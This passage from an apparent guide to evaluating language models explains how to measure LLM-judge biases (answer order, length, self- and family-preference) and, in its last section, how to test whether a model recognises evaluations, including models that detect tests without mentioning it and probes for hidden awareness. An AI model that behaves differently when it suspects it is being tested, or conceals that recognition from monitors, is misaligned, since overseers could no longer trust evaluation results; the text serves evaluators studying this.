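| The second answer wins both times | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 73 | 57 |

X wins 73% of the time when shown first and 57% when shown second, for an average of 65%. The verdict changes with the order in 20 of the 100 pairs, a flip rate of 20%. Across all 200 judgments, the first answer wins 116 times, or 58%. This is 8 points above an even split, so the position bias is 0.08. In the 20 pairs where order matters, the judge picks whichever answer comes first in 18 and whichever comes second in 2. A judge with no position preference would produce a split at least this uneven only about four times in 10,000.

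The flip rate and the position bias measure different things. If the 20 pairs had split ten and ten, X would have scored 65% in both orders and the position bias would have been zero, but a fifth of the verdicts would still have depended on the order.

Identical answers are a poor test of position bias. Zheng and colleagues found that judges always called identical answers a tie, even though the same judges showed strong position bias when the answers were merely similar.

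### What averaging repairs

Averaging the two orders removes the eight points that X would have gained from always appearing first. It splits the 20 order-dependent pairs evenly between the models, whichever answers were better. X's score should be somewhere between 55%, if people preferred Y's answer in all 20, and 75%, if they preferred X's. Only other evidence, such as human grades, can narrow that range.

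Averaging over both orders also fails to remove biases that don't depend on order. If Y's answers win because they are longer, they win in both positions and count among Y's 25 stable wins. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that averaging over orders averages a judge's preferences without correcting them.

Some evaluators declare a tie whenever the two verdicts disagree. Counting each tie as half a win gives X the same 65%, while dropping the 20 tied pairs gives 55 out of 80, or 69%. Judging each pair once, in a random order, takes half as many judgments. This cancels the order advantage on average over many pairs but doesn't measure the flip rate.

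The tie rule can make a judge less accurate. Soumik (2026), a different study also titled *Judging the Judges*, compared nine ways to reduce bias in five judges. On the LLMBar benchmark, where one answer in each pair is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal, the tie rule lowered all five judges' accuracy by 1.5 to 11 points. When a judge's verdict reversed, one of the two verdicts was usually right, but the rule replaced them with a tie, which is always wrong on LLMBar. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions where people had called 24% of the sampled pairs ties, the same rule raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points.

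Averaging probabilities avoids forced ties, but the gain may be small. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), the accuracy of a low-cost judge called JEV rose from 89.9% to 90.7% when its probabilities were averaged.

### How much order effects vary

Some current judges are almost unaffected by answer order. In the JEV study, swapping the two answers changed the verdict of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 1.5% of pairs from RewardBench, a set of preferred and rejected answers. The rate was 0.9% on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can identify the objectively correct answer. On JudgeBench's 350 pairs, the older GPT-4.1 mini chose whichever answer came first in both orders on 83 pairs, and whichever came second on 16.

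A judge's position bias on one task may not carry over to another. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of only 0.041 on MT-Bench in the 21-judge study. But *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on SummEval, a benchmark of summaries, and found 908 order-dependent comparisons. In 794 of them, it chose whichever answer came second in both orders, and in one it chose whichever came first. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight judges on answers containing advertising. Swapping the order of the answers led to inconsistent verdicts in 31% of cases on average, and in at least 24% for every judge.

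Difficulty explains part of this variation. Shi and colleagues found that verdicts were least consistent when the two answers were similar in quality. In the 21-judge study, the average flip rate rose from 10% on MT-Bench to 17% on the harder JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 4% to 2%. A swap test on easy pairs may therefore reveal little about how a judge would compare two strong models, so evaluators should test with the kinds of answers the judge will grade.

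### The length test

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so a judge that tends to choose them may be right. To separate length from quality, evaluators can edit answers in two ways:

1. Add filler. Lengthen an answer with repetition or elaboration that contributes nothing new. A sound judge should declare a tie or prefer the original.
2. Remove content. Cut an answer so that it loses something the question asked for. A sound judge should prefer the complete version.

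Each edit needs its own score. With equal numbers of padded and cut answers, a judge that always picked the better version would choose the longer one half the time, exactly like a judge that guessed. The two scores tell these judges apart:

| Judge | Picks the longer answer after filler | Picks the longer answer after a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better answer | 0% | 100% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 100% |
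| Always picks the shorter answer | 0% | 0% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% |

A test that lengthens answers only with filler would make a judge that always prefers brevity look perfect. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) shows the same problem in judges that grade answers about images. GPT-4.1 mini correctly hardly changed its scores when the researchers added an irrelevant image to a text question. But it also lowered its scores by only about 5% of the possible amount when they replaced a necessary image with a black one, so its scores were stable partly because it made little use of images.

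Evaluators should record the length of both versions of each answer. In Soumik's study, a model wrote the padded versions, and in 16 of 50 pairs the padded version was shorter than the original. An earlier analysis had assumed that the longer answer was always in the same position, which distorted the results.

The two versions should also have the same formatting. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred an answer with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose. If the padding adds a bulleted list, the test can't separate a preference for length from a preference for lists. The judge should also see each pair in both orders, so that order does not affect the result.

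Evaluators can also look for length effects in unedited answers if they know which answer in each pair is correct. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as a judge's accuracy when the longer answer is correct minus its accuracy when the shorter answer is correct. A hypothetical judge with accuracies of 90% and 70%, respectively, would have a length bias of 20 points. Part of that gap could be because the pairs with a shorter correct answer are harder.

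In single-answer grading, evaluators can compare how closely the judge's scores and people's scores follow word count. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had people and three judges rate 25 models on verbosity, meaning how much the models added disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers. The correlation with word count was 0.87 for the judges and 0.44 for the people, so the judges apparently relied much more on length itself.

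A statistical correction can remove the part of a win rate that length predicts. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes this method and evidence that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If so, the correction may also remove credit for the added information.

### Why two studies disagree about length

Norman and colleagues found almost no verbosity bias in any of their 21 judges. Soumik found that three of five judges preferred longer answers, one was nearly neutral and one leaned towards shorter answers. The choice of models can't explain the difference, because the 21 judges included all five of Soumik's.

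The second column below gives the share of Soumik's 50 padded pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. The third column comes from 25 pairs in which he cut an answer to about 40% of its length.

| Judge | Preference for the padded answer (Soumik) | Chose the complete answer over the cut one (Soumik) | Correlation between length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
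|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | 0.0035 |

Norman and colleagues took real answers from MT-Bench and correlated the difference in length with the judge's verdict. Those answers also differ in accuracy, relevance and clarity, which can outweigh a mild preference for length. In Soumik's padded pairs, the content is nearly the same, so even a mild preference can decide the verdict. Norman and colleagues' larger study suggests that length had little overall influence on one benchmark with one prompt, and they warn against generalising further. Soumik's results matter more for close comparisons, such as between two strong models where one writes much longer answers.

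Both results have weaknesses. Claude's preference for brevity amounts to a net six pairs out of 50, which could be chance. A model wrote the filler, and some readers might find its elaborations helpful. The correlations in the larger study are oddly small. Across its 2,391 MT-Bench pairs, chance alone would typically move a correlation by about 0.02, yet all 21 values lie between 0.0004 and 0.0103. The judges graded the same pairs, so they shared some of that noise, but the calculation is worth repeating from the individual verdicts.

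The prompt can also change how a judge responds to length. Soumik's most effective method combined a swap of the answer order with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria. On MT-Bench, it raised Claude's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. But it also moved four of the five judges towards longer answers on the padded pairs, with Claude going from −0.12 to +0.14 and GPT-4o from −0.04 to +0.28. A team that changes its prompt to improve agreement should run the length test again.

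### Cohen's kappa

Two graders can agree often by chance, especially if both usually give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge and a person grade the same 100 pairs:

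| | Person prefers X | Person prefers Y |
|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers X | 60 | 10 |
| Judge prefers Y | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 pairs. Each prefers X 70% of the time, so by chance they would both choose X in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs and both choose Y in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Chance agreement is therefore 58%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52.

On MT-Bench, kappa was between 33.8 and 41.3 points below raw agreement for all 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, raw agreement was 84.9% and kappa was 0.511. Correcting for chance explains only part of this gap. With three possible verdicts and chance agreement of about one third, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them. If so, a kappa of 0.511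 would correspond to about 67% agreement across all pairs. On RewardBench, which has no ties, Gemini's raw agreement was 95.6% and its kappa was 0.898, close to what the chance correction alone would give.

Kappa can also mislead when nearly all the verdicts are the same. If both graders preferred X 90% of the time, chance agreement would be 82%, and 80% observed agreement would give a kappa of −0.11. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason and instead reports raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. Evaluators should at least publish the full table of verdicts so that readers can calculate any of these measures.

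A judge's good kappa on one benchmark is weak evidence that it will do well on another. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels depend on correctness.

### Building a human-graded sample

Public benchmarks can help evaluators choose a judge, but checking its grades on a particular evaluation requires human grades for the same kind of answers.

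1. Draw the sample from the outputs the judge will grade, covering every model and type of task. Contreras selected 300 outputs across model families, behaviours and levels of judge score.
2. Include extra pairs where bias is most likely to matter, such as those with order-dependent verdicts or large differences in length, then weight the results to restore the original proportions. In the invented swap test, people could grade all 20 order-dependent pairs and a random 20 of the 80 stable ones. Each stable pair would then count four times towards overall agreement.
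3. Have at least two people grade each item independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or the models' names. If the judge belongs to the same family as a model under test, the sample should include enough of that model's answers to check for self-preference.
4. Randomise the order of the answers separately for each person. In a small human study that Soumik ran, one volunteer chose "Response 1" for all 30 pairs. Because the order was random, those choices split almost evenly between the two kinds of answer, and he excluded them.
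5. Report how well people agree with each other, beside how well the judge agrees with them. People may find the task ambiguous, in which case disagreement with the judge is not necessarily the judge's error.
6. Report the direction of disagreement too. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, three judges agreed well with people on 300 items but scored them an average of 0.21 points lower on a five-point scale.

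A larger sample makes the check more precise. If the judge agrees with the human graders on 80% of pairs, the 95% confidence interval is about 8 percentage points either side with 100 randomly chosen pairs, and 4.5 with 300. If the team adjusts the judge's prompt to match the human grades, it needs a separate set of graded pairs to measure the final agreement.

Companies sometimes update hosted models without notice, as Norman and colleagues warn, so evaluators should rerun the judge on the sample saved from the first check before comparing new grades with old ones.

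## Testing whether a judge favours its own model family

Self-preference is harder to test for than position or verbosity bias. An evaluator can swap the order of two answers without altering either, but can't change which model wrote an answer without getting a different answer. If a judge gives its own outputs high marks, it may be biased, or the outputs may be better. The same problem arises with family preference, where a judge favours outputs from related models.

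### Why a raw difference in scores cannot decide

In this invented example, two models answer the same questions, and each then grades both sets of answers out of 10.

| | Model A's answers | Model B's answers | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Judge B | 7.6 | 7.4 | 0.2 |
| Average | 7.8 | 7.2 | 0.6 |

Judges A and B each score their own model's answers 0.4 higher than the other judge does, so model A's lead over model B is 0.8 larger under judge A than under judge B. If each judge's scores are viewed separately, only judge A looks biased, because it rates its own model 1.0 above the rival while judge B rates its own 0.2 below.

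The judges differ, but these scores can't show which of them is right. Let *q* be A's true lead, and let *b* be the amount by which each judge tilts the lead towards its own model:

$$q + b_A = 1.0, \qquad q - b_B = 0.2$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives a combined bias of 0.8 but doesn't show how much of it belongs to each judge. If the true lead is 1.0, judge A is accurate and all the bias is judge B's. If it is 0.2, the reverse holds. The average of 0.6 is correct only if the two are equally biased. The true lead could also lie outside the range of 0.2 to 1.0 if both judges share some other bias. Human grades would help separate the two biases. If people put A ahead by 0.3, judge A's bias is 0.7 and judge B's is 0.1.

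*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen preferred its own answers in 52.3% of comparisons, Llama preferred Qwen's in 50.0%, and the majority verdict of three outside models favoured Qwen's in 54.5%. Judged against the outside models' verdict, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, though a comparison with Llama's verdicts alone would suggest mild self-preference.

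### Four designs and their assumptions

| Design | What it compares | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Every judge grades every model | The grades an answer gets from its own model and from other judges | The other judges are, on average, a fair standard |
| Tasks with checkable answers | The judge's choice and the correct answer | A judge that picks its own wrong answer could have recognised the mistake |
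| Pairs matched for quality | How often the judge picks its own answer from two equally good ones | The matching is accurate and neutral |
| Changed authorship labels | Grades for the same answer under different labels | A judge's response to a stated author says something about ordinary, unlabelled grading |

Researchers can also add an outside standard, such as human scores, to estimate the true difference in quality.

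### Every judge grades every model

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family judged every pairing of the four families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in all. No judge graded its own answers, so the study measured only family preference.

The obvious method is to check whether, say, the Qwen judge supports Qwen's answers more than it supports the others. But this mixes bias with quality. The average support that judge *j* gives family *c* has two parts besides the even split of 0.5:

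$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here *b* is the family's general strength and γ is the extra support that a particular judge gives that family. Comparing one judge's grades across families gives a multiple of *b* + γ, whereas comparing different judges' grades for one family cancels *b* and leaves a multiple of γ.

In the first comparison, Qwen seemed strongly biased (16.0 percentage points) and Yi unbiased (−0.4 points), but the families' bias figures had a correlation of 0.95 with their general strength. In the second comparison, all four families favoured their own answers: Gemma by 8.4 points, Yi and Qwen by 7.6, and Llama by 3.4. Yi had looked unbiased in the first comparison only because its answers were the weakest. They received 49.7% support from the Yi judge and an average of 42.1% from the other judges.

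The family effect remained after the researchers added human verdicts on 248 comparisons to the analysis. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the human verdict on a comparison is the same whichever model judges it and so can't explain a difference between judges. A more informative test would check whether judges agree with people less often when a comparison includes a model from their own family.

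Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found a similar pattern in newer models. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. The gap ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

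Measuring bias by win rates would have given different results. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the judges as a group also ranked Opus first, and its bias was 0.97 positions, which was below average. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answer in only 18.8% of comparisons, but ranked it higher than the other judges did. Raw scores can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than other judges did, presumably because it marks strictly, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher.

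Judges also ranked their family's two answers an average of 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. This average includes each judge's own answer, so it mixes preference for the family with preference for the judge's own work. But if judges had favoured only their own answers, the figure would have been about half as large. The team has not completed its physician review, so it is not yet known which judges' rankings are closer to expert opinion.

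### Comparing judges with gold judgments and human scores

Chen, Wang and colleagues used the majority verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as a "gold" judgment. They defined bias as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus their win rate under the gold judgment. Among Qwen2.5 models paired with Llama-3.1-70B, the bias was 41.7 points for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter model.

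The smallest model's result may reflect guessing rather than self-preference. A judge that guesses gives itself a win rate of about 50%, so if its answers deserve to win only 8% of the time, it will show a bias of 42 points. A bias of 2 points, by contrast, is too small to measure reliably with this gold standard. In a check on 100 comparisons, the gold win rate was 66% and the human win rate was 63%, but the gold and human verdicts agreed on only 74 comparisons.

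Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores instead. Nine models answered 596 prompts, three trained people rated each answer, and all nine models then graded the answers. The team fitted a regression which, leaving out differences between grading criteria, has this form:

$$\text{judge's score} = \delta_j + \beta_j \times \text{human score} + \gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_j\,[\text{relative's answer}]$$

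γ measures self-preference and λ measures family preference, after δ and β adjust for the judge's strictness and how closely it follows human scores. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured both their own answers and those of other models in their families. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B penalised its own answers.

This method depends on the human scores measuring quality well. Noise in those scores makes the regression under-correct for real differences in quality, so a strong model's remaining advantage can be mistaken for self-preference. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.28.

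### Tasks with checkable answers

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs of answers to mathematics, general knowledge and programming questions where exactly one answer was correct. On MATH-500, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

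Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested whether authorship explains judges' apparent self-preference. They replaced the judge's wrong or inferior answer with one from another model that had also failed on that question, then measured how often the judge preferred the replacement. Across reruns of four earlier studies, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. On open-ended questions, Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and other models' inferior answers 50.0% of the time, about the rates expected from guessing.

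About half of the results remained statistically significant. For example, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers about 20 points more often than other models' wrong answers on both MATH-500 and MMLU, although it had only 20 wrong answers to test on the first and 50 on the second. If some replacement answers came from models in the judge's family, the control may also have removed part of any family preference.

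The same objection applies to studies in which every judge grades every model. These studies compare judges on the same answers, but they don't control for how well each judge understands the question. A model that got a medical question wrong may miss the mistake when grading, and so rank its own answer higher than better-informed judges do. It might rank another model's answer just as high if that answer contained the same mistake. Some of the effect that Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues measured could therefore come from judges misunderstanding the questions rather than favouring their own family.

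### Pairs matched for quality

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) tested 20 models on 100 open-ended questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, shown in both orders, and a choice of its own answer counted only if the model made it both times. As a baseline, the researchers took pairs of equally good answers from other models, designated one answer in each pair, and measured how often the judge chose it in both orders.

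Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points.

The matching is approximate. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, twice the threshold for treating two answers as equal in quality. When three experts grouped answers of similar quality in a sample chosen to be difficult, their groupings agreed with the automatic matching on 79.8% of pairs.

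The researchers also intended the baseline to remove general preferences for a style, but it doesn't, because either answer in a baseline pair can be the designated one. The baseline rate is therefore about half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever style it prefers. A judge that prefers detailed answers and also writes them would show a positive bias even if authorship had no effect. To rule out style as the cause, other judges need to grade the same pairs.

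### Changing only the authorship label

Chae, Kim and colleagues removed writing style from the test in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (August 2026). Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, repeated this 30 times, and then graded one another's selections on a seven-point scale. Even without differences in wording, a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

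Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores, even when they didn't know who had made each selection. After the team controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, this self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when the team left out two judges whose scores varied little. On each criterion, at least 81% of those two judges' ratings fell on two adjacent scores.

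The team then paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally and labelled each one either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. Selections with the "own" label scored 0.43 points higher than those with the "other" label, while the true author made almost no difference (0.02 points). All ten judges scored the "own" label higher. For six, the "own" label raised scores above the unlabelled level and the "other" label lowered them below it.

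Labels had a smaller effect on research proposals, raising overall scores by 0.2 points out of 10 and slightly lowering feasibility scores. In the medical study, showing the models' real names reduced self-preference by about 8%. This may be because the label "your own" directly identifies the judge as the author, whereas a product name does so only if the judge can identify itself by that name.

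Evaluators should remove both kinds of label, but this won't solve the whole problem, because most of the effect in the medical study was present without names.

### Studies that found little or no family effect

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared three models' answers to the same questions in several languages. After subtracting human scores and the average effect among judges from other families, it found own-family preferences between −0.035 and +0.028 standard deviations, all consistent with chance. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), large judges graded smaller models from three families. Compared with the other judges, the Gemma judge gave its own family's model a win rate 3.8 points higher, the Llama judge 2.6 points higher and the Qwen judge 2.8 points lower. On a child-safety benchmark, *CAREBench* (2026) found that judges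 were modestly less likely to call their own family's responses unacceptable, after adjusting for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate.

These studies use different models, tasks and standards of quality, so no single figure for family preference applies everywhere. An evaluator needs to measure the preference on the judges and answers they are using.

### Proposed mechanisms

One explanation is that judges favour text they find easy to predict. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave each token in their own family's answers a typical probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for other families' answers. Adding this difference to their statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability caused the preference, because something else could make text from the same family both more predictable and more appealing. Chae and colleagues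 found no self-preference in blind judging, which they see as evidence against this explanation. But the text in their study was selected from a shared set of ready-made sentences, so one selector's text may have been about as predictable as another's.

Shared style could also explain the bias. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in one style, Llama-3.1-8B's bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. They also trained a Llama and a Qwen model on the same data, which resulted in biases of 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the standard versions. Rewriting changes how predictable a text is as well as its style, so these results don't separate the effects of the two. Awuni and colleagues found that a general measure of text similarity did not predict family preference, but this measure may miss features such as lists and headings.

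Shared errors have the best experimental support as an explanation on questions with a correct answer. Roytburg and colleagues showed that when judges fail a question themselves, they often accept wrong answers to it, whoever wrote those answers. Related models are therefore poor checks on each other if they tend to fail on the same questions. Shared errors are a less natural explanation for preferences on open-ended tasks, where often no answer is simply wrong.

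### When a mixed panel helps

A panel of judges from different families helps when their biases point in different directions. In the two-judge example, the average lead is:

$$\text{average lead} = q + \frac{b_A - b_B}{2}$$

The two biases cancel fully if they are equal and partly if they are not. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten models rated their own answers anywhere from 38% below to 90% above the ratings other judges gave them. Adjusting each judge's ratings towards the panel's consensus raised their average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81.

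If both judges also favour something that model A does more often, such as writing long answers, that preference adds the same amount to A's lead under each judge. Averaging across judges doesn't remove this added lead, even if the panel includes more judges with the same preference. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could reinforce a bias that most judges share.

Shared errors also make a panel less precise than its size suggests. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about this many independent judges:

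$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.44 provide only about as much information as two independent judges. The judges on a panel may therefore agree closely only because they make the same mistakes.

The mix of model families on a judging panel also matters. When one judge on Awuni and colleagues' panel shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel. Some of that difference probably came from the judges' sensitivity to answer order.

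The safest panel has no judge related to any model under test. Models from different companies can still be related, because a model trained on another's outputs may have picked up its style. If the evaluator can't avoid related judges, each family under test should have the same number of them, and the report should include the result without any judge's votes on its own family. People should then grade a sample of the answers, including some on which all the judges agree, because a bias that the whole panel shares will not show up as disagreement.

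## Testing whether a model recognises the evaluation and acts on it

Unlike judge bias, which changes the grade an answer receives, evaluation awareness can change the answer itself. An evaluator who suspects awareness has to test separately whether the model can distinguish a test from real use, whether its output mentions being tested, and whether recognising the test changes its behaviour. Only a change in behaviour affects the score, but developers often report the first two instead because they are easier to measure.

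One model can identify evaluations more often than another when asked, but mention them less often unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two Anthropic models. When the institute asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time and the older Opus 4.5 only 12.5%. Without prompting, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Counting only the unprompted remarks would have made the newer model seem less aware.

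### Asking models to tell tests from real use

The most direct test of recognition is prompted classification. An evaluator shows a model many transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asks which kind each one is. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the model rates a random evaluation transcript as more likely to be from an evaluation than a random transcript from real use. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

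*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic measurement of whether models recognise evaluations. It tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). AUROC reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks, in which a model works through several steps with tools.

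EvalDetectBench updates the method with 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Twelve models classified the transcripts as one or the other, with AUROC ranging from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

Part of this success may come from the mix of transcripts. Chats make up 76% of the evaluation transcripts but 56% of the real ones, and the rest are agent tasks. A judge could reach an AUROC of about 0.60 just by labelling every chat a test and every agent task real. Li and colleagues also used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the questions for each judge, which may have raised the scores slightly.

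The choice of question strongly affects the result. GPT-5.4 labelled transcripts from a software-repair benchmark as evaluations at most 5% of the time when asked about the motivation behind them, but more than 89% of the time when asked about their origin. Li and colleagues therefore chose up to five questions for each judge from a list of 20. Using Needham and colleagues' fixed set of five instead gave an AUROC up to 0.08 lower.

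Scores also depend on which model wrote the real-use transcripts. Li and colleagues had six models each judge real conversations with all six. Every judge rated the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Differences between the models that wrote the transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variance in scores, when ideally they would account for none. A judge might therefore get a higher AUROC because more of its real transcripts came from Claude. Regenerating the last few messages with the judge did not solve the problem. Li and colleagues recommend using real transcripts from the judge's own family, and offer a statistical correction for evaluators who don't have any.

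### Priming

Asking a model about evaluations can make it suspect one, an effect called priming. Suppose an unprimed judge would score every test transcript 0.7 and every real one 0.4, and the wording of the question adds 0.2 to both. Real transcripts then score 0.6, so a cutoff of 0.5 wrongly labels all of them as tests. AUROC stays the same because the test transcripts still score higher. Li and colleagues therefore prefer AUROC to the share of transcripts that a judge calls tests.

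AUROC is robust to priming only when the priming affects both kinds of transcript equally. If the question added 0.3 to the real transcripts and nothing to the tests, both would score 0.7 and AUROC would fall to 0.5. A high AUROC also doesn't show that a model would have thought about evaluations without being asked. Li and colleagues treat prompted classification as an upper bound on recognition, but this assumes that the model answers honestly, and they know of no study that has tested this assumption.

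### Suspicion in the model's reasoning

To measure unprompted suspicion, evaluators usually have a second language model read the tested model's reasoning and flag any statement that the task is a test. This avoids priming the tested model but misses every case where it recognises the test without mentioning it. The flagged share is therefore a lower bound on how often the model recognises the test, if the second model raises few false alarms.

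Williams, Sheahan and colleagues applied both kinds of measure to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). The table compares ChatGPT conversations with two groups of alignment tests, which look for misconduct such as deception and gaming the scoring.

| Measure | Alignment tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, calls the transcript an evaluation | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
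| The reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| The reasoning discusses how someone will check or score the work | 61.9–76.0% | 0.12% |

The model could identify almost every test, but in one group it mentioned this in only about one run in 80. The cues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". A model may also recognise a benchmark from its training. Some apparent false alarms in real use were reasonable, because people were informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

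These detection rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.97, well above the best result in EvalDetectBench. The difference may come from the choice of real transcripts. Williams and colleagues used ordinary ChatGPT conversations, while EvalDetectBench includes many coding sessions, which may look more like tests.

Some evaluators exclude the runs in which a model says it suspects it is being tested, then check whether their result still holds. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) did this after finding that models' reasoning differed depending on whether a cue came from the user or through a tool. Stated suspicion stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of the 15 models. Excluding the flagged runs did not remove the difference, and for three models the difference grew slightly. Stated suspicion is therefore unlikely to explain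 the result, but models could have recognised the test without saying so in many of the remaining runs.

### Classifiers trained on internal activations

Evaluators with access to a model's internals can look for signs that it recognises an evaluation without saying so. One way is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that distinguishes test prompts from real use. It uses a weighted sum of the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text.

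Test prompts usually look different from ordinary requests, so a probe may learn to detect their format rather than their purpose. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested this by varying format and purpose separately. It compared a probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B in the standard way, using benchmark questions and ordinary requests, with one trained on all four kinds of prompt in the table. The table shows how many prompts each probe classified as evaluations.

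| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was detecting format. The second probe looks much better, but Devbunova tested it on prompts from the same four sources as its training data, so it may have learned to recognise the sources. The conversational test items are only the opening lines of dialogues from another benchmark, and they may not look like tests. Neither probe classified any of the harmful requests from two safety benchmarks as evaluations. A probe trained on exam questions may therefore be of little use for a safety test.

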